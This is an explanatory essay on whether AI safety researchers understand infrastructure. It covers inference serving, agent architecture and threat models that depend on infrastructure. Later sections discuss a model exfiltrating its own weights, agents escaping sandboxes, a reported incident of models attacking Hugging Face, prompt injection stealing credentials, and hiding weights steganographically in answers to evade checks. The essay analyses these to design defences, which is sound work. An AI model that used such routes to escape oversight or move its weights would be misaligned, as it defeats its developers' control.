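# Whether AI safety researchers have the systems and infrastructure background their threat models require

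## What is the charge, and whom is it made against?

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with how artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to make that harm less likely. An AI safety researcher is anyone whose work is to understand or reduce such harm, whether at an AI company, a research institute, a university or a government body. Some work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Others evaluate what models can do and how they behave, often inside a sandbox (a computer environment meant to isolate whatever runs in it from other systems). Others write policy and may never work directly with a model.

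Much of this work rests on threat models, a term from computer security. A threat model states what could be harmed, by whom or what, with which abilities and by which path. Suppose an AI company uses an agent to maintain its software. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. In one threat model, the agent copies the company's best model to a rented server abroad. The company would lose control of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The actor is the agent, and its abilities are writing programs and using whatever passwords the job gives it. The path leads from the storage that holds the weights, across the company's network, to the rented server.

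That path depends on several claims about infrastructure, such as that the agent's account can read those files, that the network allows the necessary outgoing connections, and that nobody would notice a very large transfer. People who have spent years running such systems have an intuitive sense of whether these claims are realistic. Critics charge that few of the people who write these scenarios have that experience, and that the scenarios show the lack of it.

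The charge doesn't apply to all work in the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for example, asked experts in the field whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how that would most likely happen. An answer need not mention a network, and the charge applies only to answers that do.

### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint usually arrives as a single thought, but it contains three claims that need different support:

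- Factual claim: few AI safety researchers have a systems background, meaning working experience of building or operating large computer systems that others depend on.
- Quality claim: their risk analysis is worse for the lack of it.
- Dismissive claim: everyone else can therefore ignore their conclusions.

AI safety researchers could lack infrastructure experience without their threat models being worse for it. A team in which nobody has run a server cluster will produce worse analysis only if its conclusion depends on how clusters behave and the team neither asked someone who knew nor had a reviewer who caught the mistake. Showing that inexperience weakens the work therefore requires evidence about how researchers get their information and who checks their work, as well as evidence about their careers.

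Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without leaving the field. If that is right, a mistake about networks might go uncorrected longer than it should, because the readers best placed to spot it work outside the field. This is a reason to look for such mistakes, but it doesn't show that any exist.

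The dismissive claim is much weaker, because missing knowledge can make an estimate too low as well as too high. In the example of the agent and the weights, an analyst who doesn't know that the company caps outgoing traffic will think the theft easier than it is, while one who doesn't know that the agent's account can read far more files than its job requires will think it harder. A researcher's estimate of a risk is the true risk plus an error. Ignorance of systems is a reason to expect a larger error but not, on its own, a positive one. A critic can dismiss the estimate only if the error is positive and nearly as large as the estimate itself, and nobody can tell that from a list of the researcher's former employers.

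### Who makes the charge

My Thought Garden's *AI Safety Has Never Worked a Change Window*, by an operations engineer with twenty-eight years of experience, makes the charge briefly and bluntly. A change window is a fixed period, often in the middle of the night, when engineers may alter a live system; if the change goes wrong, they have until the window closes to repair or undo it. The engineer writes that safety lives "in the change window, not the weights," and finds the online conversation about AI safety "mostly theoretical" and too focused on papers, benchmarks and prompts tried on models in sandboxes where nothing is real.

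The post then lists what an engineer wants to know when an agent changes something in a live system: how much it can break (engineers call this the blast radius), who approved the change, whether the system can be cleanly restored to its earlier state without waking someone up, and whether the records will show why if the agent fails. These questions reflect a distinction between a model that scores well on a safety benchmark and a system that is safe to deploy. Whether a deployment is safe depends on the arrangements around the model, including a human who can actually stop it, and the benchmark score measures only the model.

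That distinction seems right, and people who work with models in production support it. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for working software engineers, even stable evaluations of a model do not always capture what it is like to use in practice, and meaningful automatic alerts for machine-learning systems are hard to build.

The engineer thinks that safety researchers are missing dangers. If a good benchmark score makes a deployment look safer than it is, the researchers' estimates of the risk are too low, and a reader who accepts the whole post should worry more about agents in live systems. The post therefore gives no reason to dismiss the field. It also does not establish the quality claim, since it names no analysis that a researcher got wrong for lack of operational experience. It is one experienced person's testimony about where problems come from in deployment, and it does not discuss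 stolen weights.

The dismissive claim comes from people like Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of the server company Oxide Computer. In his conference talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, Cantrill (2023) called the fear of extinction at the hands of a computer program "so absurd that at some level, it does not merit serious consideration." He argued from his experience with hardware. Oxide's engineers had built a new machine whose processor kept restarting itself after 1.25 seconds, although the power supply looked excellent, even when checked with the chipmaker's own testing tool. After weeks of work, they found a bug in a voltage regulator, which set the voltage correctly but failed to send the processor a message confirming it. Cantrill told several such stories and credited the rescues to teamwork, resilience and curiosity. He argued that intelligence alone would not have been enough, so an AI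 could not do engineering on its own and therefore could not build the weapons that would kill everyone.

This experience is relevant to scenarios that need a novel machine. New hardware goes wrong in ways that no document predicts, which makes those scenarios slower and less likely. The lesson may not carry over to copying files, since an agent that steals weights needs a password and a connection rather than new hardware. Concluding that an AI could not do something because it was hard for us is also a forecast about AI. That forecast was made in 2023, and agents have since taken on a good deal of software work by themselves. The podcast episode *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (2025) went through the talk and rejected its premise that physical engineering is too complex for an AI to do better than human teams, a dispute that years of debugging servers do not settle.

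Cantrill did take some risks from AI seriously, including that it makes racism and economic dislocation worse. On his slides, he also objected to people who put the risk of extinction at 5% "with zero methodology", and that objection holds whatever one thinks of his other arguments. When he accused others of misjudging how hard a biological weapon is to make, he recommended a book about the Soviet programme. That is good advice, but it counts slightly against the view that only practitioners can know these things, since it implies that other people can learn about them by reading.

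### The older form: "they do not write code"

The complaint was about programming before it was about operational matters such as change windows. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that most people who ask what would stop a superintelligent system from removing its own safeguards are "not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists." Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, lists the general version as "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders." It holds that many leading safety researchers are unqualified to judge the risk because they do not write code. Yampolskiy replies that a person need not work in a biology lab to understand that biological weapons could cause a pandemic.

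*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), the longer survey that followed, kept the analogy and added the counter-charge that people who code AI systems also have blind spots, which have already caused harm. It argued that judging the risk therefore benefits from a wider mix of people.

The wet-lab analogy works well against the dismissive claim but is weaker against the quality claim. Anybody can see that an engineered germ might kill millions, but someone with ten years at the bench knows things an outsider doesn't about how likely a small group is to succeed in making one. Threat models are full of similar questions about how likely an attempt is to succeed.

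In a footnote, the 2021 catalogue cites a chart as its source for this objection. Brian Tomasik, who had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, published the chart on the website Reducing Suffering in 2014. It plotted 23 people's views on how fast AI would go from human level to far beyond it against their years in commercial software. Those with more years tended to expect a slower rise, but there were exceptions. Bill Gates, whom Tomasik credited (arbitrarily, he admitted) with about twenty years, expected a fast rise, and one forecaster with no commercial experience that Tomasik could find expected a slow one.

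Tomasik warned that nobody should take his chart to mean that thinking about AI risk is unimportant, and he called this his most important caveat. He had put the chart together in a few hours, and his sample consisted mainly of people whose views he happened to know. He also allowed that long hands-on experience might make people less inclined to think about the big picture. The chart can't support the quality claim either, because it only relates experience to opinion, and nobody in 2014 knew which forecasters were right.

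### Which experience?

The critics disagree about what experience the researchers lack. The operations engineer wants people who have worked change windows, while Cantrill means experience of building a computer. *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024), a mathematician's blog post, complains that few people in discussions of extinction risk seem to have experience of manufacturing, materials science "or even basic woodworking". Its best evidence is an evening the mathematician and a colleague spent with coins, pliers and tape, trying to make a biased coin like those common in textbooks. They found it very hard to get even a reliable 52:48 bias without mangling the coin until it no longer looked like one. That is a good reason for humility about plans that involve physical materials, but it has little bearing on questions such as who can read the files on a server.

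Four kinds of experience matter for scenarios about servers and networks. The broadest is operating distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work together over a network and can fail separately. Operators learn how changes go wrong and how long a fault can run before anybody notices. A narrower kind is inference serving, which means running a trained model so that many users or agents can get answers from it at once. In the example of the stolen weights, someone with this experience is the person to ask where copies of the weights sit and what hardware a thief would need to use them.

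Security engineering protects systems against people or programs that try to misuse them, so its practitioners think about an opponent who adapts. Safety engineering, which developed in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, aims to prevent accidents in whole systems, where harm can occur without anyone intending it. Some safety engineers have their own critique of AI safety.

Having one kind of experience does not mean having the others. An engineer may keep a payment system running for a decade without ever facing a determined attacker. Yampolskiy gives the example that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits.

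The factual claim is too vague to be true or false until a critic says which background is missing. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* was written by a full-time safety researcher who had earlier spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm. Colleagues there built systems that had to work, including guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The researcher worked on early-stage design instead, and got a fair idea of what those colleagues did but disclaims being an expert. This example partly counters the claim if the missing background is safety engineering, but not if it is inference serving.

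Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make the reverse charge, accusing computer scientists who pronounce on AI risk of "epistemic trespassing", a philosopher's term for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or skills. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. It also found that 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check. Epistemic trespassing would also describe a safety researcher guessing how a company's network would respond to an intruder.

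### What evidence would bear on the claims

Asking people directly what they know, as in that survey, would test the factual claim better than reading CVs. Someone could ask safety researchers, for example, what happens to a running job when one machine in the cluster dies, or how an automated account gets its permissions. Career histories would still help if whoever counts them says which people are in the sample and keeps the four kinds of experience separate. Knowing who wrote and reviewed each threat model would help more, because one experienced operator may be all a team of ten needs, and a headcount of the whole field would miss this.

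One way to test the quality claim is to list everything a threat model assumes about servers and networks, have people who run such systems mark the mistakes, and see whether correcting them changes the conclusion. Incidents offer a stricter test, because researchers' expectations can be compared with what happened. One could also give analysts with and without a systems background the details of a past break-in, withhold the outcome, and see who predicts it more accurately.

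Any of these tests should count the errors and record their direction. If the errors were mostly exaggerations, a critic could fairly lower the field's estimates by about as much as the errors had inflated them, but would have to raise the estimates if the errors were mostly understatements.

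## How is a large model run, and what does running one teach?

A chatbot company's servers have to run a model too large for one chip, and they have to run it for thousands of people at once. Most of the engineering in inference serving follows from these two requirements. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online guide to running models across many chips, notes that researchers have historically done a surprising amount of work on language models without touching this engineering, since they can compute many benchmark scores without a proper serving system.

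### The path of a request

The question first reaches a router. A large service runs many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips, and the router sends the request to one of them. It chooses using periodic reports of how many requests are waiting at each copy and how full that copy's memory is. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning such services, points out that these reports may be out of date by the time the router acts on them, especially when traffic is shifting.

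Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model processes all of them in parallel. Engineers call this stage prefill, and it ends with the first token of the answer. In the next stage, called decode, the model produces one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the chip research institute imec, illustrates decode with a line from Poe. Given "Once upon a midnight", the model assigns a high probability to "dreary". The software picks a word according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

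Servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to process the whole text again for each new token. In a large language model, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens use. These don't change afterward, so the server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. With the cache, the attention work needed to generate n tokens grows with the square of n rather than the cube.

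The price is memory. For each token of text, the cache takes up:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the server stores both a key and a value, and the heads are parallel versions of the attention calculation.

A chip must also move numbers from its memory to its arithmetic units before it can calculate with them. During prefill, it moves each weight once and uses it for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode for a single user, it moves every weight in the model to produce one token, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Servers therefore process many users' requests together (batching), so that moving the weights once produces a token for each user. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a chip doing decode needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to be used efficiently. But batching shares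 only the weights. Each user has a separate cache, and the chips must read all the caches at every step.

Answers differ in length, so a server that waited for a whole batch to finish would leave places empty. Continuous batching gives each place to a new request as soon as the old one finishes. Many early systems also wasted memory by reserving one unbroken stretch for each request, often long enough for the longest possible answer (*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, 2026). *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts a technique from operating systems to reduce this waste. Its software, vLLM, cuts the cache into small blocks that can sit anywhere in memory and keeps a table of their locations. It produced two to four times the output of the best earlier systems with the same delay. When memory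 fills up, the serving software interrupts some requests and frees their blocks, and it must later recompute or reload the contents.

A big model also has to span several chips. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) lists the usual ways of dividing the work:

- Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers.
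- Expert parallelism spreads out the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the weights.
- Data parallelism divides the users' requests among chips.

When a model is split so that each chip holds a slice of every layer, the chips must exchange results at every layer, so each added chip increases speed by less. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that in fast serving, the delay of each message matters more than the volume of data. If one chip in the group fails, the rest can't finish the calculation.

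Finally, prefill and decode interfere with each other, so a long prompt from one user can delay the answers of everyone else on the same chips. Operators can cut the prompt into chunks and alternate them with decode steps, or run prefill on its own machines and send the finished cache over the network. *ARK* (2026) gives two examples of separate machines: the system behind Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a reference deployment of the model DeepSeek-V3 on 96 chips. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) found that for some mixes of traffic, the overhead of moving the cache outweighs the benefit of separation.

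### How many users fit on eight chips?

Suppose a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, has 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, or 70 GB in total. It runs on eight H100s, a chip NVIDIA announced in 2022. NVIDIA lists each chip as having 80 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second, so the eight together have 640 GB and 26.8 TB a second.

The product page lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but this figure assumes sparsity, a trick that skips some of the multiplications when the weights contain enough zeros in the right pattern. The preliminary figures that NVIDIA (2022) published at the launch include both speeds, and the speed without sparsity is half as high. Eight chips can therefore do about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 140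 billion operations. Dividing the chips' speed by this number gives about 56,000 tokens a second.

Each user also needs memory for a cache. *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (2026) calculates the 16-bit cache for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as 2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, which is 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. If the model has the same shape and each user has a context of 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel, one user's cache is 32.8 GB, nearly half the size of the model. The weights leave 570 GB free, so 17 users fit.

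At each step the chips read the weights once and all 17 caches, a total of 627 GB. At 26.8 TB a second, this takes 23.4 milliseconds and produces 17 tokens, one for each user. Total output is about 727 tokens a second, or 43 per user. The estimate based only on the chips' arithmetic speed was 78 times too high.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the figure of 56,000 tokens a second leaves out the arithmetic of attention. With a context this long, attention adds about 260 billion operations per token and lowers the arithmetic ceiling to about 20,000 tokens a second. At 727 tokens a second, the chips still reach less than a twentieth of that ceiling. The 727 is also a best case, since it assumes that memory holds only weights and caches and that the chips read it continuously at full speed. For a similar calculation about a 70-billion-parameter model on Google's chips, How To Scale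 Your Model guesses that real output would be perhaps half the theoretical figure.

When the memory is full, a step takes about as long as reading all of it once, which here is about 24 milliseconds. Output then depends mostly on how many users fit in memory. With 10,000 tokens of context each, 173 users fit, and output rises to about 7,000 tokens a second. An analyst who used arithmetic speed to estimate how many agents a stolen model could support on these chips would overestimate the number by a factor of about eight in this case and nearly eighty in the other.

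Several techniques narrow the gap, mostly by shrinking the cache:

- **Fewer bits.** Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 halves it. In the example, 34 users then fit and output doubles to about 1,450 tokens a second.
- **Shared heads.** Llama already lets 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. If every head had its own set, each user's cache would take 262 GB, and the chips would hold two users and produce about 90 tokens a second.
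- **Local attention.** Some layers can look back only a limited distance, which caps their part of the cache.
- **Prefix caching.** When requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server can compute that part once and reuse it.

How To Scale Your Model estimates that such changes can together make the cache more than ten times smaller than in the original design, though some may slightly reduce quality.

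Newer hardware helps too. The same calculation for eight chips of each generation, with the cache again at 16 bits, uses the specifications that NVIDIA gives for its Blackwell chips in the GB200 and that NVIDIA gives for Rubin, which is already on sale:

| Eight chips | Memory | Bandwidth | Users with 100,000 tokens each | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 26.8 TB/s | 17 | about 730 |
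| Blackwell | 1,488 GB | 64 TB/s | 43 | about 1,860 |
| Rubin | 2,304 GB | 153.6 TB/s | 68 | about 4,540 |

Output rises sixfold from the first row to the last, but arithmetic has also become faster. In 16-bit arithmetic, the simple method gives eight Rubin chips a ceiling of roughly 229,000 tokens a second, still 50 times what they would deliver here. In 8-bit arithmetic, the gap is wider than on the H100, about 220 times compared with 155. Memory is still the limit, and someone who learned why in 2023 would still be right, though the absolute figures they learned would be badly out of date.

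### Where is the agent?

Agents make heavier demands than chats because their contexts fill up with files, commands and results. Unlike chatbots, they also raise the question of which computer they are on. Three computers are usually involved, according to *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

The inference server holds the model's weights and generates text from the text it receives. The scaffold server runs the agent's loop. It keeps the record of the task so far, sends it to the inference server, and interprets the output. If the model proposes a command, the scaffold passes it to the execution server, which runs it in a sandbox and returns the result. The scaffold adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck.

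When an agent works on someone's laptop, its commands run on the laptop, but the weights are in the developer's data centre, and the laptop has no special access to them. The post's author often met people who were confused about this and therefore mixed up different threat models. This is one researcher's impression, though the researcher works in the field.

Cost is enough to explain most of the separation. Inference needs expensive chips, which run most efficiently when they batch an agent's requests with everyone else's. Commands mostly run on ordinary computers, perhaps a great many, so it makes sense for one central scaffold service to direct them. Redwood Research therefore expects even careless developers to use this layout. It also has safety advantages, because the scaffold can check each command before it runs, and the inference server can monitor requests with code that the agent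 doesn't control. Small set-ups are an exception. The post's author, for example, runs a personal agent whose scaffold and commands share one laptop.

Anthropic started with less separation and later changed the design. According to its *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers first put the agent's loop, its sandbox and the log of its work into one container, a sealed-off package of software that behaves much like a small computer. This was simple to build and let the agent edit files directly, but if the container failed, the work was lost. A bug in the loop, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. To tell which had happened, an engineer had to open the container, but it often held a customer's data, so in practice engineers couldn't debug it.

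The container also held credentials, the keys and tokens that prove what a program is allowed to do. To steal them, an attacker who hid instructions in a web page only had to get the model to read its own environment. Narrowing each token's permissions would have helped, but Anthropic judged that this relied on guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. Its engineers instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For many tools, a separate program now fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call on the agent's behalf. Separating the parts also cut the typical wait for the model's first output token by about 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might never use.

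Four other parts of the infrastructure come up whenever people discuss agents in a data centre:

- **Schedulers** decide which job runs on which machine and when. An agent that wants to train a small model would normally submit the job to a scheduler's queue.
- **Access policies** say which credentials open what. The weights may sit in storage in encrypted form, but the server must decrypt them to run the model, and a key service decides who can do that. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how an intruder with a cloud administrator's account could edit the policy and grant themselves access without ever breaking the encryption.
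- **Egress rules** limit the connections a machine may open to the outside and sometimes the amount of data it may send, which affects how long it would take to move the weights out. Redwood Research sees no reason for an inference server to open outgoing connections at all.
- **Logs** record what happened. In Anthropic's system, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log of a session holds every call to the model and every command with its result, so an engineer can reconstruct the whole run afterwards.

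### What operators learn

Operators spend much of their time on the ways a real system has come to differ from the diagram of how it is supposed to work. Papers about serving models or about AI risk seldom discuss these differences at length.

**Components fail together.** Suppose a service has two servers and each is down 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once 0.01% of the time, about 53 minutes a year. But they share a power supply, a network and software updates. If only a tenth of each server's downtime comes from something they share, both are down at once for more than nine hours a year.

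Failures also spread through load. If two of ten copies of a model fail when each is 85% busy, the other eight have 106% of the work they can do. Their caches fill up, they interrupt requests and later recompute them, and customers' programs resend their requests. Restarting an overloaded copy may make this worse, because it comes back with an empty cache and must read every prompt from the start. Several safeguards can likewise fail together, for example if they depend on the same login system, so a safety argument that multiplies their small failure probabilities can be wrong.

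**Configurations drift.** Someone changes a setting by hand during an outage, or updates nine machines out of ten, and the documents no longer describe what is running. This can happen in many places. LMSYS (2026), a group that works on open-source serving software, counts five layers of static configuration in a deployment, including the model, the type of traffic and how work is divided between machines. How To Scale Your Model mentions a method of spreading weights across chips that works well in training but terribly in decode, and leaving this one setting on by accident is an easy and common way to make a service ten times slower. Backup systems drift too, and because nobody uses them under real load, nobody notices until they're needed.

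A setting can stay in place after the reason for it is gone. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it neared its context limit, so engineers made the scaffold clear the context periodically. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

Temporary permissions often become permanent. An engineer who lacks the access to fix an urgent fault is given broader access for the night. Revoking that access solves no visible problem and might break something that has come to depend on it unnoticed, so people tend to put it off. After a few years, an automated account may be able to read far more than its job requires, though nobody decided that it should. An analyst won't learn this from the official access policy.

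**Test environments differ from production.** The test system has fewer users, tidier data and different accounts, and it often runs with its connections to outside services switched off. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) observes a similar problem in research on faster serving. Engineers often measure gains on benchmark requests or on short, partly released records of real traffic, although the gains depend on when requests arrive, how long they are and how much text they share. As a remedy, the paper offers a year of request records from a live service. Such differences can also distort tests of a model's behaviour, when the tested version runs with different settings from the public one.

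### What can one learn by reading?

A careful reader could work through the throughput example in an afternoon, because every number in it is public or follows from public numbers by multiplication and division. The reader would still need some help to avoid mistakes. The most prominent speed on the H100's product page is twice the one that applies here, and a reader who used it couldn't detect the error from the arithmetic. They could learn this from an experienced colleague in a minute, or from a good textbook.

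Other facts can't be learned from reading or from general experience. Whether a particular agent's account can read a particular company's weights depends on that company's setup, so even someone who has run servers elsewhere for ten years has to check, or ask someone who can. An outside expert has a better idea of what to ask and is less likely to accept the official diagram as an answer, but without checking or asking would have to guess.

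Judging how far a real system has strayed from its description seems to take practice. Anyone can memorise the four lessons above, but it is harder to know which of them matters in a given case, how long a particular kind of fault usually goes unnoticed, or whether a reassuring dashboard is measuring the right thing. Operators say they learned this from outages, but the evidence is mostly their own testimony, and people tend to overrate what they learned the hard way. Published accounts of outages could teach a good part of it, as accident reports do in aviation.

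Anthropic's experience with its container gives the operators some support. Engineers have long known the danger of depending on a server they can't lose, which they call a pet, as opposed to cattle, which they can replace. The company's engineers knew the phrase and still ended up with a pet. Perhaps they had accepted the risk in order to start quickly, which would have been reasonable while models could handle only one workspace at a time. Either way, they knew the general lesson before they began, but learned that it applied to their own design only when customers' sessions got stuck.

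## Which threat models depend on how the infrastructure works?

One way to sort threat models is to change a fact about the data centre and see whether the conclusion changes. If every AI company limited the data leaving its servers to 5 GB a day, an analyst who thought a thief could copy a large model in an afternoon would have to drop that estimate. That limit wouldn't affect the worry that training gives models goals their developers never intended.

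### Light dependence

Whether training produces unintended goals depends on what a model learns from its data and rewards. Wrong settings can spoil an experiment that tests for such goals, but knowing how data centres work doesn't tell researchers whether training produces them.

Persuasion depends on how people respond to a machine that argues well or keeps them company. The model reaches them through an ordinary product, so it doesn't have to break into anything. In scenarios about concentration of power, a small group uses its control of the best AI to gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Who owns the data centres matters a great deal there, but how operators run them mostly doesn't. In scenarios about gradual loss of human influence, people hand over one decision after another until institutions no longer need their work or consent, which could happen even if every server works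 as designed.

Many scenarios combine a step of this kind with one that depends heavily on infrastructure. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a model acquires a dangerous goal and a 50% chance that such a model then copies itself out of the company, for a combined chance of 5%. If an engineer shows that the network limits the chance of escape to 5%, the total falls to 0.5%, even though the engineer has learned nothing about the model's goals. The lower estimate applies only to escape, though, and the model might be able to do the same harm some other way.

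### Heavy dependence

**Theft of weights by people** depends on how many people, accounts and machines can reach a readable copy, including those at suppliers. Ladish (2024), who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, describes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* how Chinese attackers got plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way to others. Lapsus$, a group without state backing, got into NVIDIA by deceiving people, without using an undiscovered software flaw, and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. An analyst who considers only sophisticated hacking would therefore underestimate this threat.

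The harm after a theft depends less on the company's infrastructure. Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, so a thief could also remove the safeguards trained into a stolen model. But the thief would still need hardware to run it. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take 13 H100 chips to store, and each user's cache needs additional memory.

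**Exfiltration by a model** depends on whether the machine that holds the weights can send data out, how much it can send, and whether anyone would notice. An agent's commands normally run on a different computer from the one that holds its weights, so the agent would first have to gain access that its job doesn't give it.

**Unsanctioned deployment** outside the company depends on getting enough suitable chips. Inside the company, it depends on whether a person or program can start a job that nobody has approved and nobody checks.

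Whether **agents can leave a sandbox** depends on which connections and credentials work from inside the test environment. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in three other incidents to a third party's misconfigured test environment.

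**Estimates of how many copies could run** depend on memory. In the example of eight H100s, an estimate based only on arithmetic speed was eight to nearly eighty times too high.

**Schemes to verify how computing power is used** would let a company or government show outsiders what its chips are doing, perhaps to prove it is keeping to an agreed limit on training. They depend on whether a computing job leaves traces that identify it and whether the inspectors know about all the chips.

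### How long does it take to move a model?

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits, so transferring it over a 1 Gbit/s link takes 8,000 seconds.

| Rate of transfer | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 5 GB a day (about 0.46 Mbit/s on average) | 200 days |

AI safety researchers have proposed capping uploads because model weights are unusually large for a secret. Weights are so much larger than the text a chatbot sends that a cap might allow the text but block the weights. A customer database or a list of passwords may be small enough to fit under any cap a business could operate under.

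Whether this works depends on how much text the service produces. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes log₂ 200,000 = 17.6 bits, or 2.2 bytes. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day must therefore send out 220 GB daily, and an intruder who could use that whole allowance could send out the weights in only four and a half days.

The company can shrink the allowance by compressing the text. It puts a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on a computer outside the protected data centre. The protected servers then send only what the weaker model couldn't predict. A token that the weaker model gave probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. At an average of one bit per token, the service needs 12.5 GB a day, and stealing the weights would take the entire allowance for 80 days. The limit doesn't apply to users' prompts, which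 travel inward, or to reasoning that the model doesn't show the user.

The cap therefore works best for a huge model with modest traffic. A popular small model is harder to protect, since there is less to steal and more legitimate traffic to hide it in. At the same 12.5 GB a day, a 100 GB model would take eight days to steal.

An operator would also ask where the limit applies. If each of 1,000 servers could send out 5 GB a day, together they could send out five copies of the trillion-parameter model every day, so the limit has to cover the whole site. It also has to cover every site that holds the weights, although a company that serves a model from several data centres must sometimes copy all the weights between them. The calculation holds only while the limit is in force. If an engineer lifts it one night to move some logs and forgets to restore it, the time needed to send out the weights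 falls from months to a little over two hours.

Even a delay of 200 days does not guarantee safety. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a model may have lost its value by the time a thief has all of it, and that a leak lasting days or weeks gives a response team time to step in. The model's commercial value probably does fade, but the danger might not, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so six months later.

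### Checking the answers by running the model again

A cap on outgoing traffic still has to let through the answers a company sends its users, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. An intruder who controls the inference server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking data. Rinberg and colleagues ask how much anyone could hide this way without being caught, and model the problem as a game between an adversary and a checker.

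The adversary has taken over the inference server and has a partner outside. The two can agree on any code beforehand. The game then has four steps:

1. The adversary receives a random secret of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and a seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices.
2. The adversary writes an answer of limited length, trying to hide the secret in it.
3. The checker examines the answer and the seed. If it raises an alarm, the adversary loses.
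4. Otherwise the partner tries to recover the secret from the answer, and the adversary wins if every bit is right.

A checker is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no adversary can win with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of winning by a blind guess. The main bound comes from counting the answers the checker accepts. If it accepts only *K* different answers, the adversary can send at most *K* different messages, or log₂ *K* bits, whatever code the adversary chooses.

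For an ordinary chatbot, *K* is smaller than the variety of its answers to the same question suggests. Most of that variety comes from the seed, which determines which of the likely next tokens the software picks. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the software should pick the same token again.

In practice it doesn't always, because computers round numbers as they add them. (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the additions can change with the number of requests in a batch. The difference is usually too small to affect the next token. In the paper's experiments, it could do so at only about 2% of positions.

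An adversary can hide nothing in a position where only one token is acceptable, and at most one bit where two are. That averages 0.02 bits per token, about 0.1% of the 17.6 bits available from a free choice among a vocabulary of 200,000. Rinberg and colleagues use this two-token model only as an approximation, and they warn that an attacker might find prompts with more positions where more than one token is acceptable.

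The proposed system has a gateway that records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server then checks a random sample. The server can feed a prompt and its answer through the model together in a single prefill pass, which gives the probabilities at every position without regenerating the answer one token at a time. Prefill throughput is typically three to ten times that of token-by-token decoding, according to the paper. Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly would give stronger guarantees, but for models on the scale of Llama 2 they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

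The sample can be small. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day, at 2 KB per message, sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carry hidden data, checking 100,000 at random, or 0.02% of the total, should turn up about 1,000 that do.

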